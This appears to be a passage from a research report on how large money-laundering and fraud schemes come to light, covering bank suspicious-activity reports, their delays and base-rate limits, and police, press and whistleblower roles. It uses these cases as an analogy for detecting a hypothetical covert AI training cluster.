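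Neither the charges nor TD's plea agreement explains why the agents started watching Sze. An informant, a seizure of drug money or a report from a bank could have given them his name. The agents also seized the contents of 14 accounts at six other banks, and any of those banks might have filed better reports than TD did. FinCEN argues that clearer reports from TD would have helped investigators identify Sze sooner, which is plausible but does not show that a bank report started the investigation. Without such evidence, the case counts as one exposed by the police.

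Banking Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the case against TD grew out of the 2021 case against Sze, a customer of the bank. TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and forfeit $452 million. FinCEN separately imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, its largest ever against a bank.

The police also found another of TD's customers before the bank reported it. In early 2021, as Sze's business with TD was ending, a group of New York companies that claimed to trade in precious metals opened accounts there. The group came to TD because another bank had closed its accounts after less than a month. It moved nearly $120 million through TD in about 13 months, but TD filed no suspicious activity report until the police alerted it in April 2022.

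### The Los Angeles case

Operation Fortune Runner, a case in Los Angeles, has a clearer link to a cartel but fewer useful dates. Its indictment charges 24 people. Prosecutors allege that members of the Sinaloa cartel brought drugs into the United States between October 2019 and October 2023. They say that in January 2021 Edgar Joel Martinez-Reyes, from East Los Angeles, travelled to Mexico and arranged for a group with links to Chinese underground banking to launder the money. His associates then allegedly delivered cash to the group, often hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time, and more than $50 million allegedly passed between the two sides.

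Prosecutors first charged some of the suspects in 2023 and announced the larger indictment in June 2024. Chinese and Mexican police arrested suspects who had fled abroad. Russia, by contrast, had given Moldova little help. China may have helped partly because these brokers break Chinese currency law as well as American law.

The laundering ran for about 2.8 years if it began with the January 2021 deal and ended in October 2023, or four years if some of the same people had been laundering the cartel's money since October 2019. The end date is also uncertain, because October 2023 is the end of the period covered by the indictment and may not be when the last payment was made.

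The DEA does not say what opened the investigation. Five local police forces worked on it with federal agents, who seized about $5 million in cash along with drugs and guns. It may have begun, as such cases can, with a traffic stop or an informant in a drug gang, but this is a guess. No first warning is known either. The DEA calls the investigation "multi-year", while a news report republished by Minster Community Post calls it a five-year investigation. If it did last five years, the authorities were already investigating in mid-2019, about a year and a half before the deal in Mexico. They might then have let the laundering continue to identify more people, in which case part of the response lag was deliberate waiting. The five-year description is unconfirmed and too little evidence for this, so the case has no usable response lag.

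### A business without an end date

The stop dates in these two cases are the dates when particular groups of people stopped. Danske's non-resident business ended when the branch closed the accounts, and the Laundromat could not easily work without its Moldovan judges and court officers. The exchange between cartels and Chinese customers does not depend on a single branch or group of officials in this way. When police arrest a broker, the cartel still has cash in Los Angeles and the customer in Shanghai still wants dollars, so another broker can take over.

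Neither prosecution proves that this happened after the arrests. But the Los Angeles group was allegedly still working more than two years after agents seized Sze's cash, and banks reported similar transactions up to November 2025. The transactions in the reports that followed FinCEN's advisory span almost seven years. The wider business has run for at least that long, since the reports don't show when it began or any sign that it has ended. Statisticians call such a measurement "censored" because the observation stopped before the event did.

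The detection rate can therefore depend heavily on whether one counts brokers or networks. Suppose three brokers serve the same cartel one after another, and police arrest each of them after two years. Counting brokers gives three detections in six years, or 0.5 a year. But the network has run for six years without stopping, and the cartel may have lost only the cash the brokers held when they were arrested.

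Sze's group is the best unit to compare with Danske, the Laundromat and 1MDB because it had a known leader, its own accounts and a seizure that seems to have ended its work. But it is in the court records because agents caught it. A broker who worked through the same years and retired unnoticed would have gone undetected for longer, and would be missing from the comparison.

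## What happens to a bank's suspicious activity report

There is no public evidence that a bank's report led the authorities to the launderers in any of the four schemes. These schemes may be unusual, or this may be normal for the reporting system. The United States publishes enough about its system to follow a report most of the way from a bank's computer to a criminal case.

In a hypothetical case, a small software company in Ohio usually keeps about $200,000 in its bank account. On 1 January it starts receiving large transfers from two newly founded foreign companies, and within days it sends the money to a computer equipment distributor. By June it has passed on $20 million.

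### From alert to report

The bank's software monitors payments and raises an alert when one looks unusual. Alerts can also start outside the bank. Baer (2017), who put the banking industry's case to a congressional committee, gave the example of a critical news story about a customer. The story triggers an alert, then an internal investigation and sometimes a report, in which the bank passes on a problem that journalists found.

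Employees reject most alerts. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of its members, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The institute lobbies for large banks and considers the reporting system outdated, so it had an interest in showing how much work the system causes. But Danske's ratio for 2019 was not very different, at one report for every 17 alerts.

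An American bank must report payments of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a payment that has no apparent lawful purpose if it knows of no reasonable explanation. A true lead is easily lost here because the customer can often supply an explanation. The Ohio company could say that it is building a data centre for foreign investors and produce a contract. That would be plausible for a software company, and the bank employee handling the alert has many others to review. Jho Low got several 1MDB payments past doubtful bankers with stories that were easier to disprove than this one.

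The reports that banks do file take a lot of work, though estimates of how much vary widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares the Bank Policy Institute's figure of 21.41 hours per report with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. FinCEN counted only writing, checking and filing a report, and left out the monitoring system and the review of alerts. If the institute's figure is right, the roughly 2.2 million reports that banks and credit unions filed in 2025 took about 47 million hours, or a year's work for more than 23,000 full-time employees.

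Baer argues that banks spend some of this effort protecting themselves. Examiners measure whether a bank files reports but not whether the reports are useful, so a compliance officer is safer filing a doubtful report than leaving it out. This incentive explains part of the volume, though it didn't motivate everyone at Danske or TD.

### How late reports arrive

A bank usually has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it needs more time to identify a suspect. The best evidence of how long reports take in practice comes from the FinCEN Files, a leak of more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports, most of which banks filed between 2011 and 2017. A US Treasury official, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, gave them to a reporter at BuzzFeed News, which shared them with ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. She served six months in prison for the leak, according to ICIJ's *FinCEN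 plans to delete data on U.S. companies from beneficial ownership database* (2025).

ICIJ's *Suspicious activity reports, explained* gives a median of 166 days between the start of suspicious activity and the report. A bank that took that long to report the Ohio company would file on 16 June. It might still meet its deadline if it didn't notice the payments until late May.

The leaked reports were unusual. They made up less than 0.02 per cent of all reports filed in the main period they cover, and six large banks filed more than 85 per cent of them. They described over $2 trillion in payments, an average of nearly $1 billion per report. Ordinary reports may be faster because they concern simpler payments, or slower because fewer people are watching the customer.

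The delay matters for a covert cluster because it is longer than the four and a half months that Rahman gives for a training run at the present pace of AI progress. The buyer would have to pay for the chips before training began, so a report with the median delay might still arrive during the run, but investigators would have little time left.

Some reports are also incomplete. According to BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers*, more than a fifth of the leaked reports named a subject without giving a usable address, not even a country. An investigator may then be unable to tell which of several companies with similar names the bank meant.

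### Thirteen thousand reports a day

Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the 2025 calendar year. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the different dates are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

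All these reports go into FinCEN's database. FinCEN gave law enforcement and other users about 540 analyses in 2025, or one for every 8,900 suspicious activity reports filed. It produced nearly 400 the year before, according to its *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Even if each analysis drew on dozens of reports, FinCEN wrote nothing about most of the reports filed, so whether anyone read the Ohio report would depend mostly on someone outside FinCEN searching for it.

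FinCEN can take years to publish its studies of trends. It published a ransomware study less than four months after the period the study covered, but did not publish an analysis of identity-related activity in 2021 until January 2024. Investigators may have seen the findings earlier.

Police and prosecutors read many reports, though not all. *Anti-Money Laundering* (US Government Accountability Office [GAO], 2020) cites FinCEN's figure that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 per cent of all suspicious activity reports by December 2019. FinCEN's system counts a report as reviewed once someone has viewed or downloaded it, even if nobody followed it up. However, the FBI copies the database and told GAO that its software examines every report, so a report that no person has opened may still have been searched.

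Teams from federal, state and local agencies also meet about once a month in each of the 94 federal court districts to choose reports to investigate. If the reports were spread evenly, each team would receive about 4,250 new reports between meetings. A $20 million report about a small company might stand out for its size, but the team would have to notice that the computers mattered more than the money.

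Officials told GAO that keyword searches of the reports are unreliable because banks describe similar activity in different terms. The reporting form had no separate categories for human trafficking and human smuggling until 2018. In GAO's survey of federal investigators, analysts and prosecutors, 86 per cent of those who worked on money laundering between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports in that work, compared with 27 per cent for human trafficking and 14 per cent for the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

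GAO suggests that people outside financial crime may have been unfamiliar with the reports. The last figure is old, but it is probably the most relevant to a covert cluster, because a secret weapons programme may also buy legal equipment for a forbidden purpose, and a bank can easily mistake the payments for ordinary trade.

### Searching without a name

A search for a covert cluster would also face a statistical problem that better software can only partly solve. Suppose that 20 of the year's 4.8 million reports concern a secret purchase of AI chips, though the banks don't realise it. An agency builds a screen that flags 90 per cent of these reports (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (its false-alarm rate). Both rates are invented, and are probably better than a real screen would achieve.

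The screen finds 18 of the 20 relevant reports. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 4,799,980, or about 48,000. Investigators therefore have to read about 2,667 irrelevant reports for each relevant one. If each report takes two hours, about 50 people would need a year to read all the flagged reports.

The general formula is short. If a database holds *N* reports, of which *n* are relevant, and the screen has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, then:

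innocent files per true file = (*f* / *h*) × (*N* − *n*) / *n*

The second fraction is about 240,000 here, and the agency can't change it by improving the screen.

| Reports searched | Relevant reports | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True files found | Innocent files flagged | Innocent files per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 million | 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 48,000 | 2,667 |
| 4.8 million | 20 | 100% | 1% | 20 | 48,000 | 2,400 |
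| 4.8 million | 20 | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 4,800 | 267 |
| 500 | 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 5 | 0.3 |

Catching every relevant report hardly helps. Cutting false alarms tenfold helps a lot, but still leaves 267 innocent files for each true one. A second screen would help roughly to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If both treat new foreign companies that buy computers as suspicious, they will mostly flag the same innocent customers.

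Banks face a version of this problem when they check customers and payments against the American sanctions list, even though the list gives them the names to look for. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 per cent, or one in 2.5 million. Some banks found no true matches among their customers.

Banks' own risk labels are only slightly more useful. The surveyed banks considered about 2.36 million customers "high risk", and law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about 0.3 per cent of them. Some of the others may have been criminals whom law enforcement never asked about.

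### Searching for a name

The last row of the table shows what happens when someone already suspects the Ohio company, perhaps because an employee of the distributor has reported it. The investigator searches for the company, its owners and the firms that paid it, and finds 500 reports, including the same 20 relevant ones. The same screen now flags 18 of the relevant reports and about five innocent ones. The screen is no more accurate than before, but it flags fewer innocent reports because the search has already excluded nearly all of them.

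American investigators can find these reports in several ways. In fiscal 2025, users at 464 agencies ran more than 2.5 million searches in FinCEN's search tool, and agencies with direct connections to the data ran another 61 million. These totals cover every kind of report in the database, and FinCEN does not say how many searches used a suspect's name. An FBI system also compares the database with open cases every month and emails any new matches to the agents, according to GAO.

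Investigators can also ask banks to search their records. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency that has credible evidence of laundering or terrorism can give FinCEN the names of suspects. FinCEN generally sends names every two weeks to banks and other financial firms, which have 14 days to report any matching accounts or transactions.

In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and companies. Nearly 13,900 financial institutions took part and returned 64,259 matches, more than nine for each name. A match is only an account or a transaction and may be harmless. But an investigator can learn within about a month which banks a suspect uses, including those that never found the suspect's payments odd. Doing the same with subpoenas can take weeks or months, because the investigator first has to work out which banks to ask.

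This makes a small amount of outside information very valuable. An anonymous letter that names the right company can make a hopeless search easy, even if it proves nothing. But the Section 314(a) scheme has a stricter entry requirement, and a bare rumour might not count as credible evidence.

Banks can find some connections without the authorities. Section 314(b) of the same law lets them share information about suspected laundering or terrorism with each other, which might have exposed the contradictory stories in the 1MDB case. More than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025, up from about 48,000 the year before, but these were still only about 1.4 per cent of all reports.

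### Do the reports start cases?

Criminal investigators at the IRS, the American tax agency, searched for bank and cash reports in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. In 79.7 per cent of the investigations they opened, the main subject had appeared in a suspicious activity report. But only 11.7 per cent of investigations began with a report of any kind. Of those, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report, or about 10.4 per cent of all investigations.

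This data was the first signal in about one case in nine, although the head of the division said in a statement from the IRS (2026) that it is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) uses these figures to argue that the whole system should end. He estimates that about 275 IRS investigations that year began with suspicious activity reports. The title exaggerates the contrast, because the 28.7 million reports include routine filings about cash and foreign accounts and go to hundreds of agencies, while the 275 investigations are from the IRS alone. The FBI doesn't publish how many of its cases began with a report, but it says that 38.8 per cent of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 per cent of those into international terrorism were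 linked to suspicious activity or cash reports.

Anthony's main argument is stronger. He says that if most reports help only after someone has noticed a crime, investigators could get the same records with a warrant. The usual reply is that warrants would be much slower, and that investigators often wouldn't know which bank to name. GAO estimated that at least 74 per cent of people who used the reports had no other source for the information, or only a less efficient one.

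The system's defenders also say that secrecy hides its successes. Banks must not reveal that they have filed a report, and prosecutors cannot use one as direct evidence. The Justice Department tells investigators to treat reports much like information from a confidential source. An investigator may use a report to find a suspect's account and then obtain the bank records, and the prosecutor may see only the records. An FBI agent can also get a lead from the bureau's central searches without knowing that it came from a bank report. The lack of any mention of a report in the court papers for Da Ying Sze's case is therefore weak evidence that none helped to find him.

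Law enforcement rarely contacts banks about their reports, but this is weak evidence too, because an investigator who finds everything in the report has no need to call the bank. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports among banks that kept such records.

Secrecy explains the IRS's 11.7 per cent less well. The IRS calculated the figure from its own cases and published it to promote the reports, so it had little reason to publish a figure that was too low. It may still have missed cases that began with a tip from another agency that had read a report.

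The 79.7 per cent figure probably makes the system look better than it is, because an investigation can prompt the report that later appears to support it. ICIJ lists law enforcement requests among the things that can lead a bank to file, and some banks in FinCEN's study of Chinese networks filed only after an arrest.

FinCEN's user survey doesn't show what share of cases began with a report. Of about 1,400 users, 86 per cent said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, but a user who opened one case from a report and nine from tips could truthfully have said the same. The survey and the IRS figure can therefore both be right, although Anthony thinks they conflict. FinCEN also warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

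FinCEN's system can already show whether someone has opened a report. An auditor could therefore get better evidence by taking a random sample of closed cases and comparing when a bank first reported the suspect, when an investigator first opened that report, and when the agency opened the case. If investigators usually open the report before the agency opens the case, the reports contribute more to investigations than the IRS figure suggests. Another sample could start with reports and follow them for five years to see how many led to an investigation.

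To test blind search directly, researchers could mix reports from solved cases into a large set of ordinary ones, remove the names, and ask analysts to pick out the reports from solved cases. The results would replace the two made-up rates in the calculation above with measured ones. Little testing of this kind seems to happen now. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped.

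### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the IRS announced a programme called CI-FIRST to give banks feedback on their reports. It could make reports more useful, but it does not shorten any deadline.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed the largest change to banks' duties. FinCEN (2026) says the rule would let banks move staff and money from low-risk to high-risk customers. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that a bank's effective use of AI monitoring tools would count in its favour. FinCEN accepted comments until 9 June and proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final, so it could not apply before June 2027. Under the rule, banks might raise fewer pointless alerts, but the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal leaves the requirements for suspicious activity and cash reports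 unchanged.

Raising the thresholds would reduce the volume of reports more directly. GAO's 2020 study cites an estimate that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018 and suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent. In a later study of cash reports, GAO suggested changing the threshold to reduce the number of reports that nobody uses. The IRS replied that in 46 per cent of its investigations in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000. A higher cash threshold would make little difference to the Ohio company, which received and made all its payments by bank transfer.

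Two other changes could make such a company harder to find. FinCEN has postponed a rule requiring investment advisers to file suspicious activity reports until January 2028, so until then the rule won't require advisers to report a suspicious buyer who raises money through a private fund. ICIJ reported in September 2025 that FinCEN planned to delete information about American companies from its database of company owners. That would give an investigator who had the Ohio company's name one less way to find out who owned it.

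## Who exposes hidden financial crime in larger samples

In Singapore, bank reports did start a large laundering investigation. On 15 August 2023, more than 400 police officers raided sites across the island and arrested ten people. Within seven weeks, the police seized or froze assets worth over S$2.8 billion (about US$2 billion), including 152 properties and 68 gold bars.

*Ministerial Statement on Singapore's Anti-Money Laundering Regime* (Teo, 2023), a minister's speech to parliament, is the fullest official account. In 2021 banks and other companies filed suspicious activity reports, and signs emerged that customers had used forged documents to explain where their money came from. The police first investigated these alerts separately. In early 2022 they combined the work and found that many of the suspects were connected, some by family. They then deliberately held off on arrests and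 asset freezes for about a year and a half, because acting sooner might have led the suspects to flee with their assets.

Singapore's central bank also said that banks' reports had alerted the police, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi, CIMB used by accused in Singapore’s laundering scandal* (2023). Both statements come from a government with a reputation as a financial centre to protect. Teo denied a rival story that China had asked for the raids. Radio Free Asia (2024) notes that the raids came a week after China's foreign minister visited and that several of the accused had outstanding arrest warrants in China. Nobody could have prepared an operation of this size in a week, so the visit does not explain how the investigation began, but the earlier warrants might have helped.

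Some banks were less alert than others. The central bank later fined nine financial institutions S$27.45 million over the case. Sun and Tan (2025) report in *$3b money laundering case* that eight of them had not adequately investigated transactions that their own systems had flagged. TD had failed similarly with Da Ying Sze's network. But the Singapore network used many institutions, and the police needed only some of them to report it.

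Singapore's financial intelligence unit also has far fewer reports to read. It received about 43,000 a year between 2020 and 2022, less than a hundredth of the American total for 2025. The share of useful reports may be no higher than in the United States, but a small team can look at 170 reports a day. The suspects' family ties also helped, since one useful report could lead to several other people.

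### The Prince Group

Bank reports did much less against Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that its founder, Chen Zhi, secretly ran compounds where trafficked workers defrauded people online. Prosecutors say he began leading the group in about 2015. In October 2025 they charged him and sought the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The company rejects the accusations, and no court has tested the US allegations against Chen.

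Beijing's police had set up a task force on the group much earlier, in May 2020, according to court records that Radio Free Asia found. The task force identified 458 people who had allegedly moved gambling money by carrying bank cards between China and Cambodia. The group recruited one woman in March 2018. She handed over four cards and quit after a day, but by the end of April more than 140 million yuan ($19.5 million) had passed through her accounts.

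Chinese courts convicted low-level employees in at least seven cases, but none of the judgments named Chen, an adviser to Cambodia's prime minister. American prosecutors allege that the group bribed officials in several countries. Najib had protected himself by dismissing investigators. Chen had no power over the Chinese police, but they could not easily arrest a well-connected man in a friendly country.

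Singapore's central bank told Malay Mail (2025) and other media that the country's financial institutions had filed reports about the group since 2022. The police received intelligence from the financial intelligence unit in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Seize Assets And Issue Prohibition Of Disposal Orders* (2025). They acted against the group's assets on 30 October 2025, about two weeks after the United States and Britain announced sanctions. Radio Free Asia had published its investigation in February 2024, and this may have prompted the intelligence, since the police give only the year they received it. The Chinese police were already investigating two years before the first of these bank reports.

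The stop date is a guess because the case is still developing. Cambodia extradited Chen to China in January 2026, as DW reported. In June the United States announced further sanctions and Singapore's police named two more men under investigation, according to Wong (2026).

### Four older cases

BCCI was an international bank founded in 1972. Undercover American customs agents posed as launderers, and in October 1988 prosecutors charged the bank with laundering drug money. It pleaded guilty in January 1990 but stayed open until July 1991, when regulators in several countries closed it after its auditors reported massive fraud.

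About $7 billion from Russia passed through a few accounts at the Bank of New York between 1996 and 1999. An executive at the bank and her husband helped run the scheme. Press reports at the time traced the American investigation partly to a 1998 warning from another New York bank. The New York Times broke the story in August 1999, while the investigation was still under way.

The Azerbaijani Laundromat moved about $2.9 billion through four British shell companies between 2012 and 2014. Journalists exposed it in 2017 using leaked bank records. The companies had accounts at Danske's Estonian branch, so this case is hardly independent of the Danske case.

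In August 2016 a hacker stole bitcoin worth about $70 million from Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft was public knowledge almost immediately, and anyone could follow the stolen coins in bitcoin's public ledger, but the ledger does not show who holds them. American investigators arrested two suspects in February 2022 and seized more than $3.5 billion. The amount involved passed a billion dollars mainly because the price of bitcoin rose.

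| Case | First known transaction | First warning | Stop date | Public exposure | Who brought it to light | Run time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI | After founding in 1972 | October 1988 or earlier | July 1991 | October 1988 | Undercover customs agents, then auditors | Up to 19 |
| Bank of New York | 1996 | 1998 | August 1999 | August 1999 | Another bank, then the press | About 3.5 |
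| Azerbaijani Laundromat | 2012 | Not known | 2014 | September 2017 | Journalists with a leak | About 2.5 |
| Bitfinex | August 2016 | August 2016 | February 2022 | August 2016 (theft) | The victim, then American investigators | 5.5 |
| Singapore network | December 2020 or earlier | 2021 | August 2023 | August 2023 | Bank reports, then police | At least 2.6 |
| Prince Group (alleged) | About 2015 | May 2020 or earlier | October 2025 or later | February 2024 | Chinese police, then the press and American prosecutors | About 10 or more |

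The first date for Singapore comes from Singapore Law Watch's *$3b money laundering case*, which describes an alleged transfer that month to one of the ten people later convicted. Money probably moved before then.

By these rough figures, the six additional cases ran for a median of about 4.5 years, compared with a little over five for the main cases (Danske, the Russian Laundromat, 1MDB and Sze's network). The main cases therefore look fairly ordinary in length among large, well-known schemes. They are less representative in who exposed them, because bank reports seem to have played an early part in two of the six additional cases. This is weak evidence about how often bank reports play such a part, since a case could enter either group only after investigators and journalists had made it famous.

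### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have studied corporate fraud more systematically than laundering. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examined large American companies accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded foreign companies and those with less than $750 million in assets. They also excluded cases that judges had dismissed and those settled for under $3 million, because companies often pay small sums to end a baseless claim. This left 216 cases. Nearly all ended in settlements, so the "frauds" are strictly allegations.

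The economists read about 800 news items per case to find who first set the exposure in motion. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warning. As a check, they looked at share prices around the dates they had picked and found an average drop of about 20 per cent.

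In about 30 per cent of cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152 cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC only 7 per cent. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24 per cent. That fits the Laundromat and 1MDB, although in those cases the media relied on people who leaked documents.

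The economists credited none of the cases to commercial banks, but they relied on news reports, which would seldom mention a bank's confidential report. They point out that the same problem affects employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

The newest large survey covers much smaller crimes. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), collects 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by misusing an employer's resources, for example by billing the employer through a fake supplier. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition.

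Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24 per cent of all cases, although people sometimes quote the 43 per cent figure as the employees' share. Customers and suppliers provided many of the other tips. Banks and other financial institutions supplied 3 per cent of the tips, which exposed about one case in 80.

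The time to detection varied with the method. Frauds detected through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, those detected by automated transaction checks seven months, and those the victim learned about from the police 24 months. Monitoring may catch simple frauds early and leave the difficult ones for the police, so these figures don't show that monitoring is four times as good as police work. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months compared with eight for ordinary employees. Danske's managers and the officials around 1MDB belong with the owners and executives.

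### Why launderers have fewer enemies

Fraud usually has a victim who is close to the money. A company that pays a fake supplier loses money, and an accountant may notice. Laundering leaves nobody in the transaction worse off. The customer gets clean money and the bank gets a fee, while the people who lost the money in the original crime may be in another country and know nothing about the bank.

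Several of the groups that expose corporate fraud are therefore missing from a laundering scheme. A short seller can't bet against a shell company that has no traded shares. A fake furniture importer has no real customers to complain about missing goods, and its supposed suppliers may belong to the same launderer. That leaves bank employees, the authorities and the press. Laundering should therefore be harder to find than fraud of a similar size, although the money has to pass through institutions that are legally required to look for it.

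Some schemes combine the two crimes. 1MDB had a victim, the Malaysian state, and auditors who asked difficult questions. The Prince Group allegedly had victims worldwide, including more than 250 through one network in New York. They could complain about a stolen investment, but those who had sent cryptocurrency to a stranger would seldom have known that a Cambodian property company was behind it.

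### The schemes that are missing

Undetected frauds can't be counted directly, so in later work the same three economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many corporate frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited Enron and collapsed after the Enron scandal. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been its clients. These companies needed new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own staff now had strong reasons to examine their books.

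The economists assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse, and eight measures of misconduct supported this. They counted only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny, so fear of discovery could not have prevented them. If the two groups had committed fraud equally often, any difference in exposure came from how hard people looked:

share of frauds normally caught ≤ (exposure rate at other companies) / (exposure rate at Andersen's former clients)

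Suppose fraud was exposed at 1 per cent of other companies and 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, which faced extra scrutiny. Normal scrutiny would then have caught at most a third of the frauds. These rates are invented, but the economists' best estimate is also a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. This is a maximum because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. But nervous new auditors may have reported borderline accounts that others would have accepted, which would make normal scrutiny look less effective than it was.

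No comparable collapse has put a random fifth of the world's banks under suspicion. The review of Danske's Estonian customers comes closest. The branch had reported at most 12 per cent of the customers whom investigators later found suspicious. But the investigators chose that branch because something had already gone badly wrong, so other banks probably report a larger share. The figure also counts customers the branch reported, whether or not the authorities then stopped anything.

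The second gap in the record is schemes that someone stopped early. BSI turned away the 1MDB joint venture in September 2009. If J.P. Morgan's Swiss bank had done the same, the two refusals could have prevented the theft. The case would then have left only a few emails at BSI, and no table of billion-dollar scandals would include it. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their data and say that company boards probably stop many more frauds than their figures show.

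Choosing cases by size widens the second gap. In ACFE's survey, a third of the frauds lasted six months or less, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5 per cent that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. A sample of only the frauds above a million dollars would therefore consist mostly of long-running ones, and would make companies look much worse at finding fraud than they are.

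The effect depends on how fast a scheme moves money. 1MDB's conspirators took about two years to divert their first billion dollars, so the case would not have made the list if investigators had caught them after one year. Danske's non-resident customers moved a billion euros every 16 days on average. A scheme that fast would make the list even if someone stopped it after a month. Few famous cases were that short, which is some evidence that quick detection at this scale is rare.

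The two gaps distort the picture in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Detection is harder than the known cases suggest if many schemes are never found, and easier if banks stop many early. The gaps also affect who gets the credit, because early refusals by banks rarely make the news, while journalists' successes are always public. In ACFE's survey the media learned of only 1 per cent of the frauds, so a researcher who worked from newspapers would have missed nearly all of them.

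### Paying whistleblowers

Rewards can change who comes forward. The US False Claims Act lets people who report fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies receive much of their income from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 per cent in all other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for other features of the industries.

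Successful claimants in the sample received an average reward of $46.7 million. But 82 per cent of the employees whom the press named said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. In 2002 Congress gave whistleblowers at listed companies legal protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this brought more of them forward. They argue for extending rewards to corporate fraud in general.

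The healthcare comparison does not prove that rewards expose more fraud, because some of the employees may have reported fraud that a regulator or journalist would have found later. Even so, an earlier report can shorten a fraud, and a reward gives employees a reason to report sooner.

A Swiss banking case suggests that rewards can also bring informants forward across borders. In 2007, months after a stronger American reward scheme for tax informants took effect, former UBS banker Bradley Birkenfeld began telling American authorities how the bank helped clients hide money from the tax office. UBS paid $780 million in 2009. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme, and in 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million. He may have had other motives, including the hope of avoiding prosecution, so the timing alone does not show that the reward brought him forward.

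Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in 2010 and strengthened those for laundering at the start of 2021. The laundering programme is too recent to judge by its results, because many schemes that began after 2021 would still be hidden if they resembled the ones in the table. It is also limited because the reward is a share of what American authorities collect. A Moldovan court clerk who reported the Laundromat's forged debts to Washington might have received nothing unless the United States had fined someone.

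Criminals can pay insiders too, but they have often paid very little. Sze's gift cards to bank employees were worth about 1/800 of the average False Claims Act reward. However, a whistleblower may wait years for a reward or never receive one, while a gift card is certain. A criminal who feared that a large reward would tempt his helpers to report him could also offer them far more.

An agency that pays for information can also change whom insiders tell, because it gives them a reason to report outside their company. In ACFE's survey, whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting channel most often went to their direct supervisor. Howard Wilkinson emailed senior executives at Danske Bank, and the branch ended up reviewing its own customers.

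## How a covert AI cluster resembles a laundering scheme and how it differs

No covert AI cluster has been found so far, so the laundering cases have to serve as a substitute. Their value as a substitute depends on which parts of the two crimes match. In an invented example, the buyer is the founder of a freight company who sells his shares for $900 million, pays his taxes, and decides to train an AI model that the law forbids.

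### From clean money to a secret machine

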